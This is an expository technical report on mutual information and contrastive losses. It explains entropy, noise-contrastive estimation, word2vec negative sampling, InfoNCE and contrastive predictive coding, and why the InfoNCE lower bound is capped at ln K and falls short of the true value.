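# Mutual-information lower bounds from contrastive losses: their statistical limits and what these mean for the choice of training objective

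## What mutual information is and the two ways of writing it

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two variables are independent and grows as the dependence between them strengthens, whether the relationship is straight or curved. Ordinary correlation can miss curved relationships. Claude Shannon introduced mutual information in 1948 in his theory of communication, and researchers now use it in neuroscience, experimental design and machine learning.

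Much of the recent use of mutual information in machine learning involves contrastive losses, which train a model to pick the true partner of an item out of a set of candidates. For example, the model might receive the top half of an image and have to pick the matching bottom half. Researchers can turn the value of such a loss into a lower bound on mutual information, a figure that the true value should not fall below. This made contrastive losses attractive both for estimating mutual information and as training objectives. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no lower bound with a guarantee for every possible distribution can grow faster than the logarithm of the number of samples. Their result and the alternative they proposed use a few definitions from information theory.

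### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

To illustrate the definitions, let X be the weather and Y the forecast. Suppose it rains on half of all days and the forecast is right 80% of the time, on rainy and dry days alike. The joint probabilities are then 0.4 for rain that was forecast, 0.4 for dry weather that was forecast, and 0.1 for each of the two mismatches.

The entropy of X, written H(X), is the average of −ln p(x). Weissman (2024), in *Entropy, Relative Entropy, and Mutual Information*, calls −ln p(x) the "surprise", which is larger for less probable outcomes. If X is whether it rains, and it rains half the time, then H(X) = ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give the same entropy as exactly 1 bit, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

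Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average of −ln p(x|y), the surprise that remains once Y is known. Given the forecast, the weather matches it with probability 0.8 and contradicts it with probability 0.2, so H(X|Y) is about 0.500 nats. Conditional entropy never exceeds entropy, but a single observation of Y can increase uncertainty about X. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* gives an example in which two fair coins are tossed and X records whether at least one came up heads. The entropy of X is 0.562 nats. Learning that the first coin was tails raises it to 0.693 nats, because X then depends only on the second coin. Learning that the first coin was heads lowers it to 0, because X is then certain. The average over both cases is 0.347 nats.

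If a model assigns probabilities q(x) to outcomes that follow a distribution p, its cross-entropy is the average of −ln q(x) over those outcomes. For example, if the true probability of rain is 0.5 and the model gives it 0.8, the cross-entropy is about 0.916 nats, which is 0.223 nats more than the entropy of p. This excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p and q, the average of ln(p(x)/q(x)) under p. It is never negative, because the ratio q(x)/p(x) averages to at most 1 under p, and the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) is at most zero. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Cross-entropy is therefore never lower than entropy.

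### The ratio form and the entropy form

Mutual information compares how often two values occur together with how often they would do so by chance. The density ratio p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)) makes this comparison for a single pair. Rain together with a forecast of rain has a density ratio of 0.4/0.25 = 1.6, and a mismatch has a ratio of 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio over true pairs gives mutual information:

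I(X;Y) = average over p(x,y) of ln [ p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) ]

For the forecast, this is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.193 nats. The expression is the KL divergence of the joint distribution of X and Y from the product of their marginals, which is the distribution they would have if each kept its own frequencies but the two were independent.

The other way of writing mutual information follows the verbal definition directly:

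I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

In the example, the entropy difference H(X) − H(X|Y) is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 nats, the same value as before. Weissman proves that the two forms agree. The entropy difference is the average of ln(p(x|y)/p(x)), and multiplying the numerator and denominator by p(y) gives the density ratio p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)). This ratio is symmetric in X and Y, so H(Y) − H(Y|X) has the same value.

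When only samples from the distributions are available, a learner can estimate the ratio form from true pairs and independent pairs, which it can make by shuffling partners, without knowing how probable any single x is. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) describes the estimators of this family as classifiers in which a network learns to tell true pairs from independent ones, and the density ratio can be computed from the best such network. InfoNCE, the contrastive loss that the rest of this report focuses on, belongs to this family, as do the other critic-based lower bounds. The entropy form instead requires models that assign a probability to x, once without y and once with it. McAllester and Stratos's difference-of-entropies estimator starts from this form and replaces each entropy with a cross-entropy,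 so its estimate is not guaranteed to lie above or below the true value.

The entropy of a continuous variable, called differential entropy, uses densities in place of probabilities and can be negative. For example, a variable spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 has a differential entropy of −0.693 nats. Differential entropy also changes with the unit of measurement. Mutual information is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the unit because a change of unit shifts both terms of the difference equally. McAllester and Stratos use the fact that the mutual information of continuous variables is the least upper bound of the values obtained by sorting them into discrete bins, so a limit on what anyone can measure for discrete variables carries over to continuous ones. For discrete variables, mutual information also cannot exceed H(X), because an observation cannot remove more uncertainty about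 X than there is.

### Processing cannot add information

Suppose that a newspaper reprints the forecast and gets it wrong one day in five. The printed version now matches the weather on 68% of days, and its mutual information with the weather falls from 0.193 to about 0.066 nats. The general rule is the data-processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's notes splits the information that Y and Z together carry about X in two ways. It equals what Y carries plus what Z adds once Y is known, and it also equals what Z carries plus what Y adds once Z is known. Z depends on X only through Y, so Z adds nothing once Y is known. What Z carries therefore equals what Y carries minus what Y adds once Z is known. That last amount cannot be negative, so Z carries no more information about X than Y does.

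If the processing is reversible, the inequality holds in both directions, so mutual information stays the same. Rescaling an image, scrambling its pixels in a fixed order or compressing it without loss does not change its mutual information with anything else, although some of these versions are far harder to work with than others.

### Why representation learning took an interest

A representation is a processed version of the data, usually a shorter list of numbers, that should make later tasks easier. Without labels to indicate which features matter, one natural aim is to keep as much information as possible. *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network* (Linsker, 1987) proposed that each stage of a layered model of perception should convey as much as possible about its input, subject to constraints and in the presence of noise. Linsker later called this principle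 "infomax" and showed that, in simple models with correlated inputs, it produces cells that respond to a spot that differs from its surroundings, as some cells in the visual system do.

Infomax needs constraints because copying the input already maximises it. By the data-processing inequality, no representation can carry more information about the input than the input itself does. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) describes a revived form of infomax that avoids the most direct version of this problem. One takes two views of the same image X, such as its top and bottom halves, encodes each separately, and maximises the mutual information between the two codes. Applying the inequality twice shows that the information the codes share is no greater than the information they jointly carry about X, so the two-view objective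 is a lower bound on the infomax one. The two-view objective is also more practical, because the codes have far fewer dimensions than the images, and because the mutual information between two halves of an image is finite, whereas the mutual information between a continuous input and an exact copy of it is infinite.

### Estimating, certifying and maximising

An estimate computed from samples varies with the samples drawn. Its bias is its average over many repetitions minus the true value, and its variance measures how widely it scatters around that average. Suppose the true value is 10 nats. An estimator that always returns 5 has a bias of −5 and no variance. One that returns 0 half the time and 20 the other half has no bias but a standard deviation of 10, so a user learns very little from a single run. The usual summary, mean squared error, is the squared bias plus the variance, which is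 25 for the first estimator and 100 for the second. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, found that the lower bounds they examined had either high bias or high variance when mutual information was large.

Certifying a lower bound on mutual information is stricter than estimating it, which here means getting close to the true value. McAllester and Stratos study distribution-free high-confidence lower bounds. Such a bound is a number computed from samples that, whatever distribution they came from, is no larger than the true mutual information with high probability (at least 0.99 in their main theorem). Always answering zero meets this condition, since mutual information is never negative, so what matters is how large a certified bound can be. Many published "lower bounds" are weaker. Their exact averages over the whole distribution do not exceed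 the true value, but the value computed from a particular sample can.

Maximising is different again. Someone training an encoder wants to know which change in its parameters would increase mutual information, and can do without the value itself. Poole and colleagues give a clear case. If X is the data and Y its representation, then for any model q(x|y) that predicts the data from the representation,

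I(X;Y) ≥ average of ln q(x|y) + H(X)

with differential entropy in place of H(X) for continuous data. For real images nobody knows H(X), so the right-hand side is useless as a measurement. But H(X) does not depend on the encoder, and a constant has no effect on the direction of improvement. One can therefore train on the first term alone. A limit on certifying mutual information is not automatically a limit on training with it, and much of the disagreement over what McAllester and Stratos's theorem means in practice turns on that gap.

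### The correlated-Gaussian test problem

Testing an estimator requires data whose mutual information is known. The standard choice is d pairs of numbers (X₁,Y₁), …, (X_d,Y_d). Each number is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the two numbers in a pair have correlation ρ, and different pairs are independent.

The entropy form gives the answer quickly. A normal variable with variance v has differential entropy ½ ln(2πe·v). Before Y is known, the variance of X is 1. Once Y = y is known, X is still normal, with mean ρy and the smaller variance 1 − ρ². Subtracting the two entropies leaves −½ ln(1 − ρ²) for one pair, and independent pairs add up:

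I(X;Y) = −(d/2) ln(1 − ρ²)

Poole and colleagues used d = 20 and true values up to 10 nats, which requires a correlation of about 0.8. McAllester and Stratos used d = 128 and three much more widely spaced values, corresponding to correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Correlation ρ | One pair (nats) | 128 pairs (nats) | Typical density ratio of a true pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.032 | 4.13 | about 62 |
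| 0.5 | 0.144 | 18.41 | about 100 million |
| 0.9 | 0.830 | 106.29 | about 10⁴⁶ |

The last column is e raised to the mutual information, which equals the geometric mean of the density ratio over true pairs. It helps explain why large values of mutual information are hard to measure. At ρ = 0.9, a typical matched pair of 128-dimensional vectors is about 10⁴⁶ times more likely than it would be if its members were independent, so shuffling will almost never produce such a pair by chance. Mutual information can also be large without strong dependence within each pair of coordinates. At ρ = 0.5, each pair contributes only 0.144 nats, but 128 pairs add up to more than 18 nats.

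The Gaussian problem is a convenient but easy test. Mutual information between Gaussian variables depends only on their covariances, so estimating it amounts to estimating correlations, and Foresti and colleagues found this the easiest of their benchmarks. One way to make the test harder is to transform one variable reversibly, which leaves the mutual information unchanged. Poole and colleagues multiplied Y by a random matrix and cubed each coordinate, which made the relation between X and Y nonlinear. When the true value was 10 nats, this lowered their best estimate from 8.9 to 8.2. Foresti and colleagues also build tests from real images by pairing pictures of the same class. If the two pictures share only their class, and the class is always recognisable, the mutual information equals the entropy of the class label, which is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, for ten equally common digits.

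*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) points out that many validations draw a fresh batch at every training step, so the network cannot memorise its sample. Poole and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own experiments. It also applies to McAllester and Stratos, who drew 128 new pairs at each of 3,000 steps, or 384,000 in all. An estimator that does well under these conditions may do much worse on a fixed set of a few thousand examples.

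## How InfoNCE estimates a probability

InfoNCE is the cross-entropy of a classifier that picks an item's true partner out of K candidates. To do this well, the classifier has to learn the density ratio, even though the ratio is never a training target. The simplest version of this idea has only two classes and predates InfoNCE.

### Telling data from noise

Suppose we want to fit a probability density to data using a model that gives every point a positive score. The scores describe the shape of the density, but to get the density itself we must divide them by their integral over all possible points, called the normaliser. In high dimensions, this integral often takes too much computation. Maximum likelihood cannot learn the normaliser as another parameter, because shrinking it raises the density of every data point at once, so the likelihood grows without limit.

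Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, proposed a way around this. One mixes the data with artificial noise and trains a logistic regression to tell the two apart. Let p(u) be the density of the data at a point u, n(u) the density of the noise, and ν the number of noise points per data point. By Bayes' rule, the probability that u came from the data is

P(data | u) = p(u) / (p(u) + ν n(u))

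For example, let p(u) be 0.3 and n(u) be 0.1. With equal amounts of data and noise, the probability that a point at u is data is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The odds are 3 to 1, which is the ratio of the two densities. With five noise points per data point, the probability falls to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and the odds to 0.6, but multiplying the odds by 5 gives 3 again. A classifier with the right probabilities therefore gives the ratio p(u)/n(u), and if the noise density is known, multiplying by it gives p(u). The normaliser is no longer a problem either, because the loss penalises a wrong value. If the normaliser is too small, the model's scores are too high everywhere, so the classifier labels too much noise as data and the loss goes up.

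Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, proved that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the true density is the only optimum. The noise must have non-zero density wherever the data do, because the classifier learns nothing about a region without noise points. They also showed that the estimate is consistent, meaning that the parameters, including the normaliser, converge to their true values as the data grow.

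The estimate becomes more precise as ν, the ratio of noise samples to data samples, increases. If the noise has the same distribution as the data and the model needs no normaliser, the mean squared error in large samples is twice that of maximum likelihood when ν is 1, and 1.1 times when ν is 10. The choice of noise distribution matters less as ν grows. When ν is smaller, Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend noise that resembles the data, since a classifier can tell very different noise from the data without learning much about the data's structure.

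The method also works for pairs, with true pairs as the data and independent pairs as the noise. The ratio p(u)/n(u) is then the density ratio p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)). In the weather example, rain with a forecast of rain had a ratio of 1.6, so in an equal mixture of true and independent pairs, the best classifier gives this pair a probability of 1.6/2.6, or about 0.62, of being a true pair. A mismatch had a ratio of 0.4, so its probability is about 0.29. The goal here is the ratio itself, so the last step, multiplying by a known noise density, is unnecessary.

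### word2vec as a precursor

Word vectors made this kind of training popular. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) improved word2vec, which learns a vector for each word by predicting which words appear near it. Computing a full probability distribution over the vocabulary at each step takes time proportional to the vocabulary's size, often 100,000 to 10 million words. Their "negative sampling" objective instead trains a logistic regression to tell a true neighbour from k random words. The critic is the inner product of the given word's vector and the candidate's. They found that values of k from 5 to 20 were useful for small datasets and that 2 to 5 could be enough for large ones.

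Negative sampling is a simplified form of noise-contrastive estimation that leaves the noise probabilities out of the classifier. Its optimal score for a candidate is ln r − ln k, where r is the candidate's probability near the given word divided by its probability under the noise, and k is the number of noise words drawn for each true one. The score is therefore a log ratio shifted by a constant. Mikolov and colleagues drew noise words in proportion to word frequency raised to the power 3/4, which worked better than plain frequencies or a uniform choice, so the denominator of their ratio is not quite p(x).

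Negative sampling scored 59% on a test of word analogies and noise-contrastive estimation scored 53%, with five random words per true one. Despite this result, Dyer (2014), in *Notes on Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling*, cautioned that negative sampling is useful for learning word representations but not as a general-purpose estimator. Noise-contrastive estimation is a general way to fit a probability model, and its bias vanishes as the data grow.

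### Picking one candidate out of K

InfoNCE replaces the yes-or-no question with a choice among K candidates. For an item y, such as the word "bread", a position d is chosen uniformly at random from 1 to K. Position d holds a true partner of y, drawn from p(x|y), and the other K − 1 positions hold negatives, drawn independently from p(x). The classifier sees y and the candidates but not d. *Contrastive Coding* (McAllester, 2022) presents the method this way, as training a model to predict the position of the true partner. The negatives are usually the partners of the other items in the same training batch, so obtaining them takes almost no extra work.

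The classifier uses a critic f(x,y), which gives each candidate a score, and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax:

q(i) = exp f(xᵢ,y) / Σⱼ exp f(xⱼ,y)

InfoNCE is the average of −ln q(d). Minimising it is maximum-likelihood estimation for the position d, because the critic with the lowest loss gives the observed positions the highest probability. The classifier does not need to model x itself.

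Bayes' rule gives the best possible answer. If the positive is in position i, the probability of drawing these particular candidates is p(xᵢ|y) multiplied by p(xⱼ) for every other position j. All positions are equally likely in advance, so the probability that i holds the positive is this product divided by the sum of the K such products, one for each position. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by p(x₁)p(x₂)…p(x_K) simplifies it to

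P(d = i | y, x₁, …, x_K) = r(xᵢ,y) / Σⱼ r(xⱼ,y), where r(x,y) = p(x|y)/p(x)

Since p(x|y) is p(x,y)/p(y), r(x,y) is the density ratio. The probability that a candidate is the positive is therefore its density ratio divided by the sum of the ratios of all K candidates.

Suppose K is 4, the item is "bread", and the candidates are "butter", "engine", "small" and "river", with density ratios 3, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The ratio of 3 means that "butter" appears near "bread" three times as often as it does in text overall, and the ratio of 1 means that "small" appears there as often as usual. The ratios add up to 5, so "butter" is the true neighbour with probability 0.6, "small" with probability 0.2, and the other two with probability 0.1 each.

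The frequency of a word plays no part in this, because a common word is more likely to be the true neighbour and more likely to be a negative by the same factor, and the two effects cancel out. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of all words and 5% of those near "bread", while "butter" makes up 0.01% of all words and 0.03% of those near "bread". If the two candidates are "the" and "butter", "butter" is the positive with probability 0.75, even though "the" is far more common near "bread". The chance of drawing "butter" as the neighbour and "the" as the negative is 0.0003 × 0.05, which is three times the chance of the reverse, 0.05 × 0.0001.

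Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities are right, so no critic can do better than Bayes' rule. For the four words, the lowest average loss is the entropy of the probabilities 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, about 1.089 nats. A critic that scores all candidates equally has a loss of ln 4, or 1.386 nats. An overconfident critic can do worse than that. If it treats the ratio for "butter" as 30 instead of 3, it gives "butter" a probability of about 0.94, and the average loss rises to 1.564 nats. Training therefore pushes the critic towards the correct ratios, not just the correct ranking.

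### The factor c(y) that the loss leaves open

If all four ratios are ten times larger, at 30, 5, 10 and 5, the probabilities are still 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The loss is exactly the same, so it cannot distinguish the two sets. More generally, a critic that minimises InfoNCE satisfies

exp f(x,y) = c(y) · r(x,y)

where c(y) can be any positive function of the conditioning item. To see why, compare two candidates for the same y. The critic must give them the right odds, which fixes the ratio of their exponentiated scores but not the scale of the two. Candidates for "bread" never compete with candidates for "guitar", so nothing ties the two scales together. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, state this as a theorem, and they remove c(y) by adding an extra "anchor" class in which every candidate is a negative.

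The value of c(y) doesn't affect the ranking of candidates for one item, but it can distort comparisons of scores across items. Ryu and colleagues wanted to predict which pairs of proteins interact by setting a single threshold on the estimated density ratio. They ruled out standard InfoNCE for this task because a high score might come from a large ratio or from a large c(y).

In principle, one can recover the factor c(y) afterwards. The average of r(x,y) over independent draws of x from p(x) is the sum over x of p(x) · p(x|y)/p(x), which simplifies to the sum of p(x|y), or 1. The average of exp f(x,y) over the same draws is therefore c(y). This average is easy to compute for a small vocabulary, but much harder when a few very rare candidates account for most of it, as happens with strongly correlated vectors in many dimensions.

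CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with texts, is a current example. In *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025) write CLIP's density ratio as the exponentiated similarity score divided by a normaliser Z, which is the same quantity as c(y). Z depends on the image when the model picks a text for an image, and on the text when it picks an image for a text. CLIP trains on both tasks. If a critic were exactly optimal for both, its factor would depend only on the image and also only on the text, so it would have to be constant wherever every pairing is possible. A trained model only approximates this optimum, and Uchiyama and colleagues keep the separate normalisers.

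They also give a case in which the factor drops out. They scored training images against a single prompt, such as "A photo of pets", and gave the better-matching images more weight when training a new model. The normaliser for one prompt is the same for every image, so they could leave it out. On a test of recognising pet breeds, the new model was 2 to 8 percentage points more accurate than an unweighted one after four to six passes through the data. But the experiment is only a partial test of the ratios, because the researchers cut the scale of the scores from almost 100 to 10 to avoid numerical overflow. This made the weights roughly the tenth root of the ratios that CLIP had learned.

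### Contrastive predictive coding

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced InfoNCE as part of a method for learning representations without labels. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) learns by predicting later parts of a signal from earlier ones. The obvious way to do this is to generate the future in full, but a generative model then spends much of its capacity on detail that has little to do with the past. An image may contain thousands of bits of information, they point out, while a label for one of 1,024 categories contains only 10. CPC avoids the problem by estimating the density ratio p(x|y)/p(x), where x is a future part of the signal and y is the past.

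For speech, the method works as follows:

1. An encoder, a stack of five convolutional layers, turns the sound wave into one vector z for every 10 milliseconds.
2. A recurrent network reads the vectors up to the present and condenses them into a context vector h.
3. For each step s into the future, a matrix W_s turns h into a prediction of the vector at that step.
4. The critic scores each candidate by the inner product of its vector with the prediction, f = zᵀW_s h, and the InfoNCE loss trains all the parts together.

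The paper calls this critic log-bilinear because the logarithm of the estimated ratio is linear in z for fixed h and linear in h for fixed z. In principle any positive score would work, but with this simple form the encoder and the recurrent network do most of the modelling. After training, researchers discard the matrices and use z or h as the representation.

Van den Oord and colleagues trained this model on 100 hours of English speech to predict 12 steps (120 milliseconds) ahead. They then froze it and trained a linear classifier on the context vectors to recognise 41 speech sounds, or phones. The classifier was 64.6% accurate, compared with 39.7% for one trained on standard hand-designed acoustic features and 74.6% for a network of the same design trained on labels from the start. For images, they trained a similar model to predict lower rows of patches from the rows above. A linear classifier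 on its features reached 48.7% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, about 9 points above the best earlier method that learned features without labels.

The model learns little if the task is too easy. When it predicted only two steps ahead, phone accuracy was 28.5%, barely above the 27.6% of an untrained network. Accuracy was 65.5% when all the negatives came from the same speaker and 64.6% when they came from a mixture of speakers. Excluding negatives from the positive's own recording lowered the mixed-speaker accuracy to 57.3%. A possible explanation is that the distribution of the negatives is the denominator of the ratio in the derivation. If every negative comes from another recording, the speaker's voice is often enough to identify the positive, so the critic gains less from learning which sound comes next.

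### Binary and ranking objectives compared

Both the binary loss and the K-way loss recover density ratios when the critic is flexible enough. Real critics have a limited number of parameters, and in that case the two can give different answers. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, compared them for models of the form

p(x|y) = exp s(x,y) / Z(y)

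where s is a score and Z(y) is the normaliser that makes the probabilities for each y add up to 1. Their "ranking" objective is a softmax over one positive and several negatives, and it is the same as InfoNCE when the negatives come from p(x). The critic is then s(x,y) − ln p(x).

The ranking objective is consistent if some setting of the model's parameters gives the correct p(x|y) after normalisation. The binary objective also requires Z(y) at this setting to be the same for every y. The ranking objective does not depend on the factor c(y), so Z(y) can vary, but the binary objective compares every pair with the same noise level, so its scores must be on one common scale. This condition is hard to meet in a language model, where y is the preceding words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million two-word contexts, and the scores for each context would have to add up to the same total.

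Ma and Collins give a small example of what goes wrong. There are two equally common items, A and B, and two candidates. The unnormalised score (the exponential of s) is θ₁ for the first candidate given A, and θ₂ for the other three combinations. The true values are θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 3. For A, the scores are 1 and 3, so the normaliser is 4 and the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75. For B, both scores are 3, so the normaliser is 6 and both probabilities are 0.5.

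With half of the noise on each candidate, the binary objective must use a single value of θ₂, divided by a common normaliser, to represent probabilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5. The best fit is their average, 7/12, or about 0.583. The estimate for θ₁ is the correct 0.25. Given A, the estimated odds of the first candidate against the second are therefore 3 to 7, while the true odds are 1 to 3. More data or more negatives would not correct this error.

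| Combination | True probability | Binary objective | Ranking objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate, given A | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Second candidate, given A | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Either candidate, given B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ranking objective handles this correctly because it compares only candidates for the same item. Given B, the two scores are equal for any θ₂, so B doesn't affect the parameters and only A determines the odds.

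One remedy for the binary objective is to give each conditioning item its own normalising parameter, but the number of parameters then grows with the number of items. When Ma and Collins raised the number of conditioning items from 100 to 400 in a simulation with 16,000 training examples, the binary objective's error grew even with the extra parameters, while the ranking objective's error did not depend on the number of items.

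Under its own assumption, each objective converges on the truth with any fixed number of negatives, even one. More negatives improve precision. Ma and Collins proved that with m negatives per positive, the large-sample mean squared error of the binary objective differs from that of maximum likelihood by at most a constant divided by m, and that of the ranking objective by at most a constant divided by √m. Both therefore approach the efficiency of maximum likelihood as m grows. The faster rate for the binary objective does not show that it is more precise, because both results are upper bounds and rest on different assumptions.

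On real text, the objective with the weaker guarantee did better at first. Ma and Collins trained language models of three sizes on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and measured perplexity (e raised to the cross-entropy per word, so lower is better). They also tried a penalty that pushes the normaliser towards 1 for every context.

| Training objective | Small | Medium | Large |
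|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 111.5 | 82.7 | 78.4 |
| Ranking, 1,600 negatives | 110.6 | 81.7 | 77.5 |
| Binary, 1,600 negatives | 104.8 | 81.5 | 75.9 |
| Maximum likelihood with penalty | 105.4 | 79.9 | 77.0 |
| Ranking with penalty | 105.4 | 79.8 | 75.0 |
| Binary with penalty | 104.8 | 82.5 | 75.7 |

Ma and Collins suggest that these networks are flexible enough to keep the normaliser nearly constant by themselves, so the binary objective's extra condition roughly holds. The penalty also helped maximum likelihood, which doesn't need a constant normaliser, so part of the binary objective's lead probably came from the constraint reducing overfitting. With the penalty, the ranking objective was best for the medium and large models, and the binary objective kept a slight lead for the small one.

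The mutual information between X and Y is the average of ln r(x,y) over true pairs. Averaging the trained critic's scores over true pairs would give this value plus the average of ln c(y), which the loss does not determine. Van den Oord and colleagues instead used the value of the loss, where c(y) cancels out, and showed that ln K minus the InfoNCE loss is a lower bound on mutual information.

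## How the InfoNCE loss becomes a lower bound on mutual information

A classifier that gives each of the K candidates the same probability has an InfoNCE loss of ln K. If X and Y are independent, no classifier can do better on average, because nothing distinguishes the positive from the negatives. A loss below ln K is therefore evidence of dependence, and van den Oord and colleagues stated how much dependence it implies:

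I(X;Y) ≥ ln K − InfoNCE loss

The loss here is the exact average over the distribution, not the value for one batch.

### The proof

Poole and colleagues gave the first proof of this inequality, and Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, gave a shorter one. Both use the same quantity. Let the positive be in position 1 (the positions are interchangeable, so this loses nothing), and let

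g = K · exp f(x₁,y) / Σⱼ exp f(xⱼ,y)

This is K times the probability that the classifier gives to the true partner. The average of ln g is therefore ln K minus the InfoNCE loss, and the task is to show that it cannot exceed I(X;Y). Song and Ermon's argument has three steps:

1. Swap y for an item that is unrelated to all K candidates. The K softmax probabilities still add up to 1, and no position is now special, so each probability averages 1/K. The average of g is therefore exactly 1.
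2. Multiply the probability of each such unrelated combination, p(y)p(x₁)…p(x_K), by g. The products are never negative and, by step 1, they add up to 1. They therefore form a probability distribution, which we can call q.
3. In training, the combinations follow p(x₁,y)p(x₂)…p(x_K) instead. The KL divergence of this distribution from q is never negative. When we write it out, the probabilities of the negatives cancel, which leaves the average of ln r(x₁,y) minus the average of ln g, where r is the density ratio. The average of ln r(x₁,y) is I(X;Y), so the average of ln g is at most I(X;Y).

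Poole and colleagues start from the fact that the negatives are independent of the true pair, so adding them to X does not change its mutual information with Y. They then use an older bound, which holds for any positive function g of the candidates and y:

I(X;Y) ≥ 1 + average of ln g over training draws − average of g over unrelated draws

For the g above, the last average is 1, so it cancels the 1 at the start and leaves the InfoNCE bound.

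Neither proof requires a good critic, so the inequality holds even for an untrained network, although the bound may then be negative. However, the critic must not depend on the samples used to compute the loss. A network that has memorised its training pairs can have a loss close to zero on them even if X and Y are independent, and the formula would then give almost ln K when the true mutual information is 0.

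The negatives must also come from p(x). Suppose X and Y are independent, but the negatives come from a different collection of pictures that look nothing like X. The classifier can then find the positive without using y, so the loss can fall to zero and the formula again gives ln K, although the mutual information is zero. Ryu and colleagues state the inequality for any pair of distributions, one for the positive and one for the negatives. In this form, ln K minus the loss is at most the KL divergence of the first distribution from the second. Averaged over y, this divergence equals the mutual information only if the negatives follow p(x). If all the negatives come from the same speaker as the positive, as in one of van den Oord and colleagues' experiments, the formula instead bounds the information that the past carries about the next sound beyond the speaker's identity.

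In practice, a batch of K pairs supplies K choices, one for each y, with the partners of the other y's as negatives. These choices share data, so they are not independent, but the inequality holds for the expected loss of each one and therefore for the average over all K.

### The best possible value and the log K ceiling

The lowest possible InfoNCE loss belongs to the classifier that gives the Bayes probabilities from the previous section, in which each candidate's share is its density ratio divided by the sum of all K ratios. The loss is then the entropy of the position d that remains once the classifier has seen y and the candidates. Before that, all positions are equally likely, so the entropy of d is ln K. The best possible value of the bound is therefore

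ln K − H(d | y, x₁, …, x_K)

This is the mutual information that the item and the candidates carry about which candidate is the positive. In the "bread" example with four candidates, the remaining entropy was 1.089 nats, so this set of candidates carries ln 4 − 1.089 = 0.297 nats about the position of the positive.

Any other critic gives a lower value, and the difference is the average KL divergence of the Bayes probabilities from the critic's probabilities. The overconfident critic in the same example had a loss of 1.564 nats, 0.475 above the minimum. Its value is −0.178 nats, which is worse than assuming independence.

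The bound can never exceed ln K, whichever critic is used, because the loss cannot be negative. The loss is an average of −ln q(d), and the probability q(d) is never greater than 1. With 64 candidates, the bound cannot exceed 4.16 nats, or 6 bits, however strongly X and Y depend on each other.

For the bound to reach a mutual information of I nats, K must therefore be at least e^I. For the Gaussian test problems with 128 pairs, e^I is the typical density ratio in the first section's table, and it is already about 100 million at a correlation of 0.5. Computation becomes a problem well before K is that large because, as Song and Ermon point out, a batch of K pairs requires K² critic scores. For a mutual information of 10 nats, K must be at least 22,027, which means about 485 million scores per batch.

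Poole and colleagues note that the best critic does not depend on the batch size K, so one can train it with small batches and use a large batch only to estimate mutual information.

Song and Ermon estimated the mutual information between an image and its top rows, then between two independent images and the top rows of both, for which the true value is exactly twice as large. The ratio of the two InfoNCE estimates was far from 2 unless very few rows were used, and it approached 1 with many rows. The ceiling would produce this result, because once the mutual information for a single image exceeds ln K nats, both estimates are just below ln K. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because critic-based estimators without a ceiling failed the same test. Song and Ermon suggest initialisation and saturation of the training objective as possible causes.

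### The exact shortfall

The bound is below the true value even when ln K is far above it. To see by how much, let r̄ be the average of the K density ratios r(x₁,y), …, r(x_K,y), with the positive again in position 1. For every set of candidates,

ln r(x₁,y) = ln [ r(x₁,y) / r̄ ] + ln r̄

Over training draws, the left-hand side averages to I(X;Y). The ratio r(x₁,y)/r̄ is K times the Bayes probability of the positive, so the first term on the right averages to the best InfoNCE value. This value therefore falls short of I(X;Y) by the average of ln r̄.

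This average is also a KL divergence. For a given y, consider two ways of producing K candidates. In the first, one position, chosen at random, holds a true partner of y and the others hold independent draws from p(x). In the second, all K positions hold independent draws. The probability of a set of candidates under the first, divided by its probability under the second, is exactly r̄. Hence

shortfall = average over y of KL( (1/K) Σᵢ p(xᵢ|y) Πⱼ≠ᵢ p(xⱼ) ‖ Πⱼ p(xⱼ) )

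The shortfall measures how well one could distinguish a set that contains a partner of y from a set that contains none. The InfoNCE loss does not count this information because its candidate set always contains a partner. The full mutual information is the sum of this shortfall and the information the candidates provide about which of them is the partner.

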